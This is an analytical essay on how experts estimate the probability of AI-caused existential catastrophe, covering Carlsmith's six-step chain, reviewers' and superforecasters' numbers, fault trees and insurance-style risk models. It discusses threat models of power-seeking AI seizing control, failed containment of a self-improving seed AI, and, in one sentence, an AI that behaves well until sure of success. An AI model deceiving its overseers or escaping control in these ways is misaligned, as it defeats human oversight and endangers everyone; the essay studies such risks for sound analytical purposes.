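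Scoring rules may also push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster with a wide range of plausible answers will choose one near the top. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The best answer under the rule is about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. But the rule creates no bias in this case, because 0.5% is also what the forecaster should believe, given an even chance that the risk is 1%.

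titotal describes other ways in which judgment can go wrong. Most people do not know the population of Tanzania, but they know enough about countries to place it somewhere between ten thousand and a billion, which limits how wrong they can be. Nothing similar limits the probability of extinction, so errors can be far larger. People also tend to stay close to whatever number they have just heard or seen, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. titotal thinks it explains why the public's answers changed so much with the answer format in the tournament's experiment. For extinction from AI, the two medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million, and at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of hundreds. Experts may anchor on each other. If a prominent researcher says 5% and others settle near that figure out of respect, their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

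Forecasters have replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only in vaguer words, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's "negligible". Numbers also help people find out why they disagree. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and a colleague puts it at 10%, and they discuss a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in 20,000 if it happened. The colleague gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%. They now know that they expect very different things in the near future, and they can wait to see who is right.

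The other benefit is accountability, because anyone can later check whose forecasts were better. In the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, some commentators wrote confidently that it would not happen. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate of the chance of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion.

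This defence works well for cyberattacks and invasions, because people eventually learn whether they happened. Tetlock's solution to vague predictions was to agree on a measure, set a deadline and wait, but Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer and more definite events, such as AI's results on a test or its effect on jobs. So the two sides mostly disagree about whether forecasting those events accurately is a reason to trust a forecaster on extinction.

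Harford, an economist and newspaper columnist, raises a different problem, which would apply even to a perfect estimate. He describes a manufacturer of mainframes, the large central computers that companies once relied on. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not seriously consider whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, so even a correct forecast would have misled them. A probability of catastrophe similarly leaves out what form the catastrophe would take. Two governments could both accept a figure of 10% but need quite different plans if one expected a superintelligence to seize control and the other expected institutions to fail one after another over decades.

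### Does uncertainty make the risk small?

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that published estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and giving a high estimate can show commitment in the AI safety community. They leave aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has the burden of proof.

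In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Another early reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right. They can consistently say that advocates of restriction have not made their case, but they need separate evidence for their claim about how restrictions would affect the risk.

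Alexander criticizes a cruder version of the mistake, which he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. It concludes that things will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander asks readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and few people would find that reassuring. They also couldn't get a low probability of disaster by listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance, because the answer would depend on how finely they divided the list.

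Ignorance alone doesn't justify a high or low estimate, and Alexander's own rule for total ignorance also fails here. He would give a 50% chance to a statement he knew nothing about, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". But someone equally ignorant about AI's future couldn't give 50% each to extinction, a permanent dictatorship and a golden age, because the total would be 150%.

People may have to use poor estimates anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but NASA still had to launch or delay. The paper argues that rough, disputed expert judgments are all anyone has in such cases, and that people can't avoid deciding because doing nothing is also a choice.

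### What quiet years can show

If AI keeps improving without a catastrophe, that may be evidence that the risk is small. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was and when they expected it.

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% per century and another at 10%, and both think the risk is the same every year. The first forecast implies that humanity has a 0.99^(20/100), or 99.8%, chance of surviving the next 20 years, and the second implies a 0.9^(20/100), or 97.9%, chance. If humanity survives those 20 years, the evidence favours the first forecaster by the ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, which is only about 1.02. Someone who initially found the two forecasts equally credible would now give the lower one a 50.5% chance of being right. The ratio would reach 20 to 1 only after roughly 3,100 years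 without extinction.

Very high forecasts with short deadlines are easier to test by waiting. If somebody gives an 80% chance of extinction within ten years and a sceptic gives 1%, a decade without extinction favours the sceptic by about five to one. If the forecast were 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range, the same decade would favour the sceptic by only about 1.1 to one.

But many people who worry about AI don't think the risk is constant. If nearly all the danger begins with superintelligence, the years before it arrives should be quiet whether superintelligence turns out to be deadly or harmless, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. The forum essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* develops this argument and adds that more dramatic news may not help either. If a new AI model discovers many unknown security flaws in software, people who expect to lose control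 of AI may conclude that its abilities are advancing faster than safety work and raise their estimates. Others may expect the scare to make governments act, and lower theirs. The essay contrasts this with asteroids, where new measurements of an orbit move all reasonable estimates towards the same answer.

The essay goes too far when it says that even a thousand years of safe AI would not get the two sides to agree. That could be true of a thousand years without superintelligence. But if superintelligent systems had been running for centuries and everyone was still alive, people who had expected them to kill everyone at once would have been wrong. A similar distinction applies to the proposal in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) that people should stop and reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels basically like mid-2025. A lack of change by then would count against predictions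 that superintelligence would arrive soon, but it would be much weaker evidence about what superintelligence will do when it arrives.

Extinction also leaves nobody to record it, so people who look back at history always find that humanity has survived, however great the danger was. If a thousand inhabited planets each had a 90% chance of being destroyed, historians on the hundred or so that survived would find the same record of survival as historians on planets that were never in danger. Beard and colleagues call this gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow". It is a reason for caution about arguments based on humanity's long survival of natural hazards. It matters less for AI at present, because hardly anyone thinks that past AI systems could have killed everybody.

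Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence. If asteroids of a certain size hit Earth with a probability of 0.4% a year, there is about a two-in-three chance that a century of records will contain no impact. Astronomers can improve their estimate by also counting the asteroids that pass close by. Harford describes an attempt to learn about AI from smaller events, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which Tetlock is involved. AI forecasters estimate the probability of harms ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

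The results for smaller harms will show how well these AI forecasters predict such harms. To say anything about extinction, researchers would have to extend a pattern far beyond the data, as titotal did with terrorism. Some catastrophes might not fit any pattern of smaller ones. An AI system that planned to take control might behave well until it was sure of success, in which case there would be no near misses to count.

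### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Physicists have sometimes been able to calculate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, and their results can be extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why readers shouldn't take such results at face value. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. To find the actual risk, we have to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

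P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means the argument is sound. Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a million, but its argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk is 5% if it does. The first term of the formula is just under one in a million, and the second is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. The total is about 500 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

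Serious mistakes in research are common enough to matter. One analysis of biomedical research estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 produced 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin relied on an incomplete theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before physicists knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

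Ord and colleagues' main example is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet, and one influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. For the Large Hadron Collider in Europe,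 *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^-40, although nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

But the formula doesn't make every small risk large. The total in the example above depends mostly on the 5% risk if the argument is flawed, which is the hardest number to estimate. If that risk were 0.01%, the total would be only about two in a million. Critics have asked whether the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do so, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

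titotal gives a good example of what happens when people ignore this restriction. A man named Ed knows little about volcanoes, and a friend asks him for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, roughly 700 times lower. Ed is right that he might be mistaken, but he needs some reason to think an eruption is likely if he is.

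For AI, this argument matters most when the estimate is very low or very high. A forecaster who puts the risk at one in a billion would need extraordinary confidence in their reasoning. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is much less sensitive to possible errors. If we treated it as a calculation with the same 1% chance of a flaw, and the same 5% risk if it is flawed, it would rise only to about 0.43%. Doubt also lowers very high estimates. If an argument makes catastrophe 99% likely, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is about 81%.

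### Would better methods help?

Researchers who study existential risk have long known that their estimates are weak. Tonn and Stiefel wrote in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013) that no existing estimate of the risk of human extinction came from a suitably rigorous method. In 2020, Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. Every source they reviewed that discussed AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. For other hazards, estimates based on data and models can also disagree. Two analyses of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic used the same simple model, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

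Beard and colleagues rated ten estimation methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness of results. Every method had at least one low rating. Individual opinion was easy to obtain but rated very poorly for handling uncertainty. Bayesian networks, which map how different failures affect each other's probabilities, rated well on rigour and uncertainty but need a lot of skill and knowledge of the system. For AI, they recommended structured discussion among experts, such as the Delphi process, instead of simple surveys.

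Experts have since tried this in the Delphi study of late 2025. A structured process can make experts explain their reasoning and consider other people's, but it can't give them evidence that nobody has.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied to the review in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He argued that most of the studies had not measured existential risk. The probability of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, for example, is the probability of a war multiplied by the probability that the war does enough damage to be an existential catastrophe. If the first is 20% and the second 5%, the risk is 1%. Most studies had estimated only the first probability. Estimating the second requires research on how survivors would cope. AI forecasts need this research too, because people might regain control and rebuild even after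 an AI system caused enormous damage.

Baum also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use, and concluded that good risk analysis has no shortcuts. He questioned whether the numbers are always worth the effort. If an action reduces a risk and has no disadvantages, people should take it whatever the size of the risk, and officials often learn more from the analysis behind a number than from the number.

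In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but said that researchers could easily do better on both. They pointed out that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can contain value judgments. For instance, people could agree that AI systems will run the world, that everyone will be comfortable and that no one will be able to vote the systems out, yet disagree about whether this is a catastrophe, and no forecasting method can settle that disagreement.

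## Can the risk be broken into steps and calculated?

In his nuclear war example, Baum multiplied the probability of war by the probability of the damage it would do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith applied the same method to AI. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps and got a risk of about 5% by 2070. He gave a reason for every number and invited readers to substitute their own, so we can see where they disagree with him.

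### Carlsmith's six steps

The method uses the chain rule of probability. The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first happens, and so on:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that make and carry out plans and understand what they could do with power over people. These systems would also outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. He gave a 65% chance that such systems will be possible and affordable to build by 2070. If they are, he thought it 80% likely that people will have strong incentives to build them. The other 20% is mostly the chance that collections of specialised programs will do the same work without planning.

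He then gave a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that look attractive to use but would seek power in ways nobody intended. He was very unsure about this step. Developers might remove most of the danger just by training systems against every visible attempt to gain power, and ordinary testing might catch many of the remaining problems before release.

If safe versions do turn out to be much harder to build, Carlsmith put the chance that systems in use will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage at 65%. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected smaller incidents to give some warning, but he feared that the least cautious developers would carry on and that others would follow to avoid being left behind. He gave a 40% chance that the trouble would then grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power, and a 95%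 chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. The result is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without stating which steps had changed. The answer would have doubled if he had raised each of the first five numbers by only 15%, so that 65% became about 75% and 40% became 46%. When he tried the lowest and highest values he found plausible, he got answers from about 1% to about 40%. He also said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

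### What other people got from the same steps

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review the report and give their own numbers. It later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. The table compares Carlsmith's numbers with the superforecasters' medians and the numbers given by three reviewers: the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad. The reviewers' numbers come from Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and the medians come from his *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

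| Step | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 30% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 15% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
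| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 0.4% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's. Most of that gap comes from two steps. Their numbers differ by a factor of 750 on the difficulty of building safe versions and by a factor of 190 on the permanent loss of power. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted people would lose control for good. Kokotajlo thought people might get no useful warning and would respond badly if they got one.

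The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps gives about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster using their estimates and about 14% using his, so they nearly agree on that question. But the superforecasters thought people would almost always regain control afterwards. They also gave only a 40% chance that a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics, so he sees less reason to defer to good forecasters on it. He lowered his confidence a little after seeing their answers.

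### Does a long chain push the answer down?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, thinks the method made Carlsmith's figure much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people try to look reasonably uncertain and so give each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying n such steps gives a result near 1 in 2^n, which is one in eight for three steps and one in 64 for six. A forecaster could therefore lower the estimated risk just by dividing the same story into more steps. Soares found a little of this effect in his own estimates of the risk of catastrophe, which were 77% for a three-step version of the argument and 69% when he quickly filled in all six steps.

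He also thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and AI researchers take safety seriously and are good at it. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% will conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. A forecaster who is moderately unsure about everything can therefore get a low or a high risk, depending on which outcome they break into steps.

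Carlsmith replied that the second calculation only works if humanity needs all three things, and it probably doesn't. People might survive with less time, or the problem might be easy enough for researchers who aren't especially competent. He also pointed out that some events do need many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should consider each part separately, because with a single overall guess you could overlook how much has to happen. His own shorter version of the argument had three steps and also came to about 5%. This is only weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in six steps when he wrote it.

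The reviewers' answers give some support to Soares. Kokotajlo multiplied his steps to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%, partly because he thought a long chain biases the answer downwards. Garfinkel was surprised that his numbers came to only 0.4%. In a comment on the published reviews, he wrote that he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent, and that the chain might have biased him. The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians, but this is weaker evidence, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products.

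We can't tell from this whether the direct estimates are better. Garfinkel may have given the steps probabilities that were too low, or his vague impression of the risk may have been too high. A forecaster who gets two different answers should at least work out which of the step estimates they don't really believe.

### When the steps share a cause

The chain rule is always correct, but people can easily forget that each probability must assume all the earlier steps have happened. The resulting error can be surprisingly large.

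Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9. We don't know which, and we think the two values are equally likely, so the average probability for each step is 0.5.

If the six uncertainties are independent, learning the true probability of one step tells us nothing about the others. The overall probability is 0.5^6, or 1.6%. That average covers very different situations:

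| Steps with probability 0.9 | Chance of this situation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 53% |
| 5 | 6 in 64 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 15 in 64 | 0.66% |
| 3 | 20 in 64 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 15 in 64 | 0.008% |
| 1 | 6 in 64 | 0.0009% |
| 0 | 1 in 64 | 0.0001% |

The median is 0.07%, less than a twentieth of the 1.6% average. More than half of that average comes from the one situation in 64 in which every step is likely.

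Now suppose that one hidden fact sets the probabilities of all six steps, and that they are equally likely to be all 0.9 or all 0.1. The overall probability is the average of 0.9^6 and 0.1^6, which is about 27%. Each step still has an average probability of 0.5, but the overall risk is 17 times as high as it would be if the steps were independent.

The chain rule gives the same 27% if the forecaster takes the earlier steps into account instead of using 0.5 every time. The first step has a probability of 0.5. If it happens, the forecaster should become 90% sure that this is the dangerous situation, so the second step has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If that happens too, the third has a probability of 0.89, and the later ones are very close to 0.9. Multiplying all six probabilities gives 27%.

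For AI, the hidden fact could be how competent governments and companies are. If developers have already released systems that do a trillion dollars of damage, they have probably ignored many warnings and may ignore the next one too. A very fast take-off could also make several steps more likely at once by leaving less time to test systems and correct mistakes. Soares gave the example of the COVID pandemic, which he saw as a warning about dangerous biological research that governments would fail to act on. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, and said he was considering raising his probability for the permanent loss of power because trillion-dollar disasters and complete defeat might be more closely linked than he had assumed.

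Carlsmith was less convinced that every step is connected. How hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments behave. But one person's estimates for the steps can still move together even if the steps don't affect each other. He gave the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute and has argued for decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky might be right about the subject in general, so someone who learned that he had been right about the first few steps would have reason to raise their estimates for the rest.

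### Can uncertainty “dissolve” the risk?

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates, who writes online as Froolow, reached a more reassuring conclusion using the same kind of chain of steps. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. The survey adapted Carlsmith's steps, assumed that someone would build artificial general intelligence, and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately order an AI to cause. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

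Bates then borrowed a method that three other researchers had used to study why humans have not found alien civilisations. In each of 5,000 simulations, a computer picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates summarised them all as a risk of 1.6%. (This has nothing to do with the 1.6% in the example above, which is a coincidence.)

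The simulations mostly gave low risks because one very low answer makes the product small, and no later answer can raise it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that product unchanged. Bates thinks people miss this because they expect high and low answers to cancel out.

The mechanism is real, but it doesn't justify lowering the overall probability to 1.6%. When a computer draws the answers independently, the average of the products must equal the product of the averages, apart from random variation, so taking account of uncertainty can't lower the average. Bates puts the simple average at perhaps 15%. Bates got 1.6% by using the geometric mean of the odds instead, which involves converting each of the 5,000 simulated risks into odds, multiplying them together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into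 a probability. This better reflects a typical simulation, but it gives little weight to the few in which the risk is very high. In the six-step example, an insurer who set prices using the typical risk of 0.07% would charge far too little to cover its losses, because the disaster would happen 1.6% of the time.

The random draws also removed any connection between one person's answers. A respondent who thinks AI will be hard to make safe may also think it will be hard to stop, but the simulation could combine that person's answer to the first question with an optimist's answer to the second. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". It would be better to multiply each person's own answers first and then compare the results across people.

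Bates's stronger claim is that humanity more likely than not lives in a world where the risk is below 3%. But the simulations combine the opinions of 42 people, and nobody knows whether those opinions are a good guide to the world. Bates's practical advice is more convincing. If the risk is either very low or very high, finding out which is more useful than arguing about the average. Bates suggests starting with whether people could contain an AI that tried to take power, because answers to that question helped a lot to distinguish the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones. The experts also differed most from everyone else on this question, giving an average probability of 76% that such an AI would disempower nearly all of humanity, compared with 57% for the whole group.

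### Which catastrophes can a model count?

A chain also leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips one of its steps. Carlsmith's 5% excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to take power for themselves, and failures in which no AI seeks power. Even for power-seeking AI, he calls it a lower bound, because someone might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he told Soares that he doubted they made up close to half of the risk.

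Eli Lifland, another forecaster who reviewed the report, gave 30% for Carlsmith's route and about 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2022), he complained that the report focuses on how to avoid one catastrophe, when it should focus on how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made the related point that a low figure for a narrowly defined risk may give people a false sense of security, because other dangers are counted in a different category.

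Engineers use fault trees to calculate the risk of a disaster that could happen by several routes. A fault tree starts with the disaster at the top and works down through the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means all the failures below it must happen, so engineers multiply their probabilities if the failures are independent. An OR gate means any one of the failures below it is enough. For example, if each of ten independent projects had a 5% chance of building a dangerous machine, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

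Baum and his colleague Anthony Barrett drew such a tree for AI. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, begin with a "seed AI", a system that people build and that can then improve its own software or hardware. It produces a succession of more intelligent AIs, ending in a superintelligence that can take over the world and uses its power to cause a global catastrophe. The upper part of the tree has six conditions, and all of them must hold:

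- superintelligence through this kind of self-improvement is possible
- somebody builds a seed AI
- attempts to contain it fail
- people fail to give it safe goals
- it doesn't develop safe goals by itself
- nobody can deter it from acting on unsafe ones

Barrett and Baum assigned no numbers because they thought many would be too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They used the tree to find ways to reduce the risk. For example, review boards might stop a dangerous project before it built a seed AI, and other AIs might prevent a superintelligence from taking over.

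Barrett and Baum's tree covers only this scenario, so it gives a risk of zero if AI never improves itself in this way, however much harm AI does by other means. For their model, they also assumed that humanity's loss of control over its future is not in itself a catastrophe. The tree would therefore not count a superintelligence that ruled over comfortable but permanently powerless people, although Carlsmith gave a 95% chance that a similar outcome would be an existential catastrophe. His chain covers more cases because it doesn't require self-improvement or a single dominant AI, but it still requires AI systems that seek power.

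Suppose the true risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 were 10%, with 3 percentage points coming from self-improving AI that kills nearly everyone, 3 from power-seeking systems that people develop gradually, and 4 from institutions that fail one after another without any AI seeking power. If every input were correct, Barrett and Baum's tree would give 3%, because it covers only the first source, and Carlsmith's chain would give 6%, because it covers the first two. We can therefore learn very little about complex risk from a low estimate in either model.

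### Can engineers and insurers do better?

Governments increasingly want AI companies to assess such risks. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but doesn't define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to find out which methods from other fields might work. It focuses on people using AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some forms of loss of control.

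Nuclear engineers first used fault trees on a large scale in a 1975 American study of reactor safety. They could do so because they knew the parts of a reactor and most of the ways each part could fail. Nobody has a similar list of parts and failures for an AI model that can write software, give medical advice and run a business. Such a model can also produce a wrong answer that looks right, so its users may not notice that it has failed. One proposed adaptation of the method for AI therefore has assessors trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm and place each risk in a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability.

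Models of specific harms can draw on more data. Companies already estimate their losses from hacking by combining how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Suppose criminals attack a group of companies 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $5 million of damage with each success. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI triples the number of attacks and doubles the success rate, the expected loss rises to $600 million. The companies could take the original figures from their own records, but they would have to estimate AI's effect using experiments or expert judgment. Jackson and colleagues note that existing cyber risk models assume human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable. These models don't account for AI systems that attack on their own, or for abilities that change quickly.

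SaferAI, a non-profit where several of the workshop report's authors work, is one of the organisations trying to develop better models. One approach examined in the report is to write out each path from an AI ability to a particular harm, then estimate how likely and how severe it is. Another is to use a Bayesian network, which can account for a later stage of a cyberattack succeeding only if the earlier stages did. Researchers can update the network with results from AI tests, simulated attacks or real incidents, but they still have to estimate how much harm those results imply. A model's score on a hacking test may be precise, but somebody must judge how much the model would help a criminal who faces a real company's defences, and experts find it difficult to give reliable numbers for this.

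Estimating the risk of biological attacks involves even more guesswork. In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams of researchers played terrorists planning an attack, and access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. This is evidence about only one step, planning, and only for the models of that time. The exercise couldn't measure how many people would want to carry out an attack, or how many people an attack would kill.

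*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using methods from insurance to estimate the risk of harms that have never happened. One group would write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the estimates, and the groups would repeat the process. The aim is to get people to consider events that nobody has imagined yet, so that risk estimates don't depend only on past disasters.

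Carpenter and colleagues cite terrorism insurance in the United States as a precedent. A government programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. They had to estimate the damage to property, the cost of closed businesses and the medical bills of workers in the area. Insurers know a lot about the buildings and workers they cover in Atlanta, so they can make a reasonable attempt at this. But they were not asked to estimate how likely the bomb was, so the precedent supports only the easier half of what Carpenter and colleagues ask underwriters to do, which is estimating the losses.

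To combine the estimates, they start from a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events up to time t, each Z is the cost of one event, and X(t) is the total loss. Events occur at random at a steady average rate. If they occur once every five years on average and cost an average of $10 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, although 82% of years will have no loss.

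The result depends heavily on how the costs vary. In the simplest version, they follow an exponential distribution, and only about one event in 22,000 costs more than ten times the average. Under a power law in which a tenfold increase in cost makes events 32 times rarer, about one event in 160 does. A few years of data on small AI incidents could not show which distribution is closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues then turn to a more general model, but they stress that no model can assign a cost to a disaster that nobody has thought of.

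Carpenter and colleagues hope that detailed stories will make people less alarmist as well as less complacent, because a story with many specific steps gives underwriters more chances to notice something implausible. This may not always work, because people often find a vivid, detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. Their recommendation to keep the writers and the underwriters separate should help.

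Interactions between harms are the hardest thing to include in these models. In the basic insurance model, one event doesn't make the next more likely or more expensive. But an AI-assisted attack on a power grid could also shut down the hospitals that a city would need in an epidemic, and records of past blackouts and epidemics wouldn't show how much worse the two would be together. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of risks. The 24 kinds of risk in the Delphi study form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. In a Bayesian network, if an event depends on ten others that each either happen or don't, modellers may need 1,024 separate probabilities for that event alone. They have no data for most of these combinations, and experts are unlikely to be able to fill the gaps, since they struggle to estimate even one probability reliably.

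## Why do some people expect an intelligence explosion?

People have argued for about sixty years that a self-improving AI, like the one in Barrett and Baum's tree, would lead to superintelligence. The argument has several versions with different premises, so an objection that defeats one version may not affect another.

### Four versions of the argument

Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also said that human survival depends on building such a machine early, according to organism.earth's *All quotes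 from Irving John Good*.

Good's first step follows from his definition, but an explosion also depends on the size of each improvement. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and designs a successor that scores 150. The successor designs one that scores 175, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none reaches 200. Good also needed to assume that the gains don't shrink this fast and that each new machine doesn't take much longer to design than the last. His famous passage doesn't argue for either assumption.

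In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divides the argument into three steps. AI will reach human-level intelligence, then exceed any human, and then exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents it. Chalmers allows years or even decades for each of the last two steps, so someone can accept his conclusion and still expect a slow take-off.

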